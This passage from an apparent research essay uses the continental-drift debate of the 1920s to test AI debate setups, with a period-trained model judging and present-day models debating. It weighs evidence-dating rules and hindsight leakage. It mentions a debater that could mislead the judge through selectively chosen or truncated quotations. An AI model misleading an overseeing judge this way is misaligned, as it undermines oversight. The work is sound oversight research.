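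Du Toit checked many more lines of print. He spent five months in South America in 1923 and published a comparison with South Africa in 1927. His best argument concerns the way a layer of rock changes from place to place. Let $A$ be a point near the Brazilian coast and $A'$ a point further inland in the same layer, with $B$ and $B'$ the corresponding points in Africa. If $d$ measures how much the rock differs between two points, du Toit reported more than one layer in which

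$$d(A,B) < d(A,A') \quad\text{or}\quad d(A,B) < d(B,B').$$

The rock near one coast resembled the rock across the ocean more than it resembled its own continuation inland. We would expect this if the two coasts had once been close together.

Schuchert counted 51 similarities in du Toit's summary, but he replied that geologists had long known of such resemblances and explained them with a land bridge. The number matters less than how well each similarity separates the two answers. For a piece of evidence $E$, the odds change by

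$$\frac{P(\text{moved}\mid E)}{P(\text{stayed}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{moved})}{P(\text{stayed})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{moved})}{P(E\mid\text{stayed})}.$$

Du Toit listed remains of related dinosaurs on both sides of the Atlantic, but these barely change the odds, because the animals could have walked across a land bridge. Du Toit conceded that the distribution of animals could not settle the matter. A land bridge does much less to explain why the rocks match.

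The strength of this evidence also depends on whether the similarities are independent. Suppose a judge starts with a 5% probability that the continents moved, and each similarity is only 1.1 times as likely if they moved as if they didn't. Fifty-one independent similarities would multiply the odds by $1.1^{51} \approx 129$ and raise the probability to 87%. If the 51 amount to five independent facts, it rises to only 8%. A good debate would raise this point, which doesn't depend on anything learned after 1930.

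### The case against it

The American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on drift in New York on November 15, 1926. The papers appeared as *Theory of Continental Drift* (van Waterschoot van der Gracht, Willis and colleagues, 1928). Contributors had more than a year to write them, so anyone choosing a cutoff in 1927 would have to exclude the volume, even though the meeting had already taken place.

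Many objections concerned the fit between the continents. Schuchert, in *The Hypothesis of Continental Displacement* (1928), found gaps of up to 1,500 miles when he tried to close the Atlantic. He added that the two sides shared at most 5% of their fossil species, but would have shared 50% to 75% if they had been a single land mass. Chester Longwell showed that Australia fits rather neatly into the Arabian Sea, although the rocks there don't match, so a similar outline alone proves little. Bailey Willis argued that drift would have broken up the coastlines and destroyed their resemblance.

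Wegener himself pointed out a further difficulty. American geologists had reported traces of ancient ice near Boston and elsewhere, in places that he believed were 10 to 20 degrees from the equator when the ice supposedly formed. He wrote that if any of these deposits was truly glacial, it flatly contradicted his theory, and he knew of no published doubts about their glacial origin. Later work showed that none of them came from ice sheets of that age. A careful judge in 1930 could not have known this and should have counted the deposits heavily against drift.

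The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys raised the physical objection. According to the Linda Hall Library, he called the hypothesis impossible in 1924 because a small force cannot push a continent across a sea floor that resists strongly enough to raise mountains. Arthur Holmes, in *Radioactivity and Earth movements* (1931), gives Jeffreys's figures for the two forces that Wegener favoured. One, a pull towards the equator caused by the earth's bulging shape, is at most about 5,000 dynes per square centimetre, roughly the pressure under five centimetres of water. The other, the drag of the tides, would have to be ten thousand million times stronger and would then stop the earth's rotation in about a year.

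A rough calculation shows how far short the first force falls. A column of rock three kilometres high, with a density of 2.7 grams per cubic centimetre, presses on its base with

$$2.7 \times 980 \times 300{,}000 \approx 8 \times 10^8 \text{ dynes per square centimetre},$$

or about 160,000 times as much. But Jeffreys's argument rules out only these two forces. Some other force might have moved the continents, and in 1929 Wegener wrote that research on the forces was still in its infancy.

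Bob also faces a physical objection if he relies on a land bridge. Continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor and float on denser material, so a bridge of continental rock should not sink. Du Toit thought such doubts about the physics should not rule out either drift or land bridges.

Historians disagree about how much the lack of a force to move the continents mattered. Planet-Terre's *Arthur Holmes, 1929, Radioactivity and Earth Movements* (2011) treats it as the main objection, while the historian Naomi Oreskes starts from the premise that geologists did not reject drift for that reason. Two historians might therefore give very different estimates of the probability that the evidence justified, and the experimenter may have to settle for scoring this case against the later answer.

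### How the dating rule changes what the judge reads

Holmes, a British geologist, proposed a force that Jeffreys had not ruled out. He argued that radioactive elements heat the material beneath the crust, so it circulates slowly, like soup in a pot. Where a current rises under a continent and spreads out, it pulls the continent apart. This is close to the modern explanation. Whether the judge may read it depends on how the experimenter dates it.

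Lewis quotes a letter of December 1927 in *Arthur Holmes' Scientific Legacy* in which Holmes told Schuchert that he was developing the idea. Holmes presented it in a lecture to the Geological Society of Glasgow on January 12, 1928. The *Geological Magazine* printed a short summary without illustrations that year, but the full paper came out only in 1931. Planet-Terre lists the paper under 1929, the date attached to the part of the journal it appeared in. Holmes also published diagrams of the currents in a German article in Basel in 1930, and *Swiss and Alpine geologists between two tectonic revolutions. Part 2* reproduces three of them.

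| Rule for dating a document | What a judge with a cutoff at the end of 1930 reads |
|---|---|
| First presentation | The full paper of 1931, wrongly dated to the 1928 lecture |
| Date attached to the journal volume | The full paper of 1931, wrongly dated to 1929 |
| Printing, in English | The short summary of 1928 |
| Printing, in any language | The summary and the German article with diagrams |
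| Writing, whether printed or not | Both of these, the society's minutes and Holmes's private letters |

Dating the full paper to the lecture would let in three years of later work. Holmes states in a closing note that he added references to papers published after the lecture. He also mentions the 1929 eruption of Vesuvius. The argument also changed. In the society's minutes, Holmes identifies the middle layer of the crust as diorite, but in the printed paper he prefers amphibolite, partly because of a colleague's recent research.

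The full paper would also give Alice a much stronger argument. Holmes assumed that the material beneath the crust is only 1/700 as radioactive as ordinary basalt and calculated that it would still produce about $142.5 \times 10^{17}$ calories a year. All the world's volcanoes release about $6 \times 10^{17}$, roughly a twenty-fourth as much. Since volcanoes could not carry off that much heat, he concluded that moving continents would, with old ocean floor sinking in front of them and new floor forming behind. The minutes include the currents but not this calculation. Bob could still answer that Holmes called his own treatment almost entirely qualitative.

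The printing date is the right rule here, and the file should include only documents in languages the imagined reader knows. For a British geologist who reads German, it would contain the summary and the Basel article. If the same judge gave drift a 35% probability with this file and 55% with the 1931 paper added, the dating rule alone would have changed the judge's estimate as much as a successful debate.

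The rule also applies to Jeffreys's figures for the two forces. They are taken above from Holmes's 1931 paper, which a judge in 1930 could not have read. The experimenter would have to copy them from Jeffreys's own earlier publications, such as the second edition of *The Earth* (1929).

Wegener's fourth and last edition needs a new translation. O'Hara (2018) notes that the 1924 English version followed the third German edition. The fourth did not appear in English until 1966, and Krill points out that its translator wrote "continental drift" where Wegener used a German word for displacement.

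### The dispute under each method

A period model such as talkie has the right cutoff, and its training text probably doesn't reveal that drift was later accepted, unless a geology book from after the cutoff slipped in. But the model may be too weak to evaluate the physics. Its context holds only about 1,500 words, and du Toit's summary chapter alone is nine pages long. Its training text is also almost entirely English, so the version of Wegener's argument in it is probably the earlier one, which says less about currents. Adding other languages, which Levine and colleagues describe as a high priority, would help here.

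A short invented debate could test whether talkie can follow the main argument. In this debate, villagers find a barge two miles from its mooring. Bob proves that the wind was too weak to push it, and Alice replies that nobody has measured the current. A competent judge would recognize that Bob has ruled out one cause but hasn't shown that the barge didn't move. If talkie fails this test, its verdict on Jeffreys and Wegener would be uninformative.

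Using a model whose ordinary training ended before the dispute was settled is impossible here. Such a model would need a knowledge cutoff in the early 1960s at the latest, but even the series of small models with yearly cutoffs only go back to 1999.

A present-day judge given an evidence file could read all of du Toit and most of the symposium, but its weights still contain plate tectonics. To check whether the judge is using later knowledge, the experimenter can ask how likely it is, on the evidence in the file, that ice left the deposits near Boston. In 1928 even Wegener knew of no published doubts that it had, so a judge that answers 10% is probably using later research.

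A present-day model told to play a geologist of December 1930 has been trained on later accounts of which side won. The experimenter also has to decide which geologist it plays. According to Krill, most geologists in the southern hemisphere were by then using displacement as a working hypothesis, while American geologists mostly rejected it. A persona from Johannesburg might therefore favour Alice, and one from Yale might favour Bob, before the debate began.

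Even a perfect imitation of a scientist of the period would not help. Lewis quotes a letter to Schuchert in which the American geophysicist William Bowie called Holmes's idea "even more impossible than Wegener's hypothesis". Bowie could not see how one force could send one continent west and another east. In Holmes's lecture, a rising current spreads out in two directions, which answers the objection. A judge that follows the arguments should give Alice credit for this answer, but a model imitating Bowie faithfully would ignore it.

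The costs differ greatly. Anyone can download talkie, but a different cutoff would require a new model. By a common rule, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model of talkie's size needs

$$6 \times (13 \times 10^9) \times (260 \times 10^9) \approx 2 \times 10^{22}$$

operations. A present-day processor that manages $4 \times 10^{14}$ a second would need about 14,000 hours. At $2 to $3 an hour that is roughly $30,000 to $40,000, before anyone has paid for collecting and cleaning the text. The cost of an evidence file in the table is a guess.

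| Method | Dates it can reach | Leakage that remains | Capability | Cost | Test most likely to expose failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period model | Any date with enough surviving text, including 1930 | Late books in the training text, modern feedback in post-training | Low, very short debates at best | Free for talkie, tens of thousands of dollars for a new model of its size | The barge debate for weakness, questions on later geology for leaks |
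| Model whose training ended before the answer | The last few years for strong models, not 1930 | Early reports of the outcome | High for the newest models | Ordinary use, plus the wait for a dispute to end | Questions about recent findings in the same field |
| Evidence file | Any date with surviving documents | Everything in the weights, and hindsight in the selection | That of the model reading it | Several weeks of skilled work | The Boston deposits, or a file with the findings reversed |
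| Instruction to play a geologist of 1930 | Any date, in name only | Everything in the weights | That of the model playing the part | One paragraph | A verdict before any evidence, from two different personas |

### Combining the methods

The most promising combination for this dispute uses talkie as the judge and two present-day models as the debaters. The debaters do the reading that talkie cannot, and the judge still has no information about which side of the drift dispute won. The debaters may only quote from the evidence file, and a program checks each quotation. Each debater gives three 150-word speeches, for a total of 900 words, which leaves about 600 for the question and instructions.

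Talkie's limited ability to reason is still a weakness of this arrangement, although selecting short quotations reduces it. The debaters' hindsight is another, because it can influence the judge through their choice of quotations. In the symposium volume, the Dutch geologist Gustaaf Molengraaff described the ridge down the middle of the Atlantic as the scar where the continents had torn apart. Krill found no sign that this persuaded any opponent, but a modern debater knows that the ridge became central to the later theory and would probably quote this passage first. The experimenter could repeat the debate using only passages that other authors had discussed in print before 1931. If Alice does much worse under this rule, hindsight probably helped her choose her quotations, although the rule would also remove good evidence that people at the time had overlooked.

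Checking quotations would not stop a debater from cutting them short. In his 1928 review of du Toit's book, Schuchert quoted du Toit as saying that arguments from the distribution of animals could not decide the question, and presented this as a lack of faith in fossils. He left out the rest of the sentence, where du Toit explained that sunken land bridges could account for the same distribution. A program comparing words would have marked the quotation as genuine, so it should give the judge the whole sentence, even though that takes up some of talkie's limited space.

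Using talkie for all three roles would remove the debaters' hindsight, apart from any leaks in talkie's training. The experimenter would still have to choose the extracts. A poor result would probably reflect the weakness of all three participants. Comparing the two versions would not isolate the effect of hindsight, because present-day debaters also argue far better than talkie.

A third combination gives a present-day model the evidence file, the persona and the instruction to forget, in all three roles. It costs little, and every participant can follow the physics. However, the instruction does not remove the judge's knowledge that drift was later accepted, so its verdict would probably favour drift or, if it overplays the persona, reject drift too firmly. This version is useful for finding errors in the file and for producing speeches that talkie could judge later.

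An experimenter could also run the same procedure twice, once on drift with talkie as the judge and once on a recent dispute with strong models that never saw the outcome. The second run would show whether the procedure works when the participants can reason well. But neither run would test how a strong judge that truly doesn't know the outcome weighs a theory that took decades to settle.
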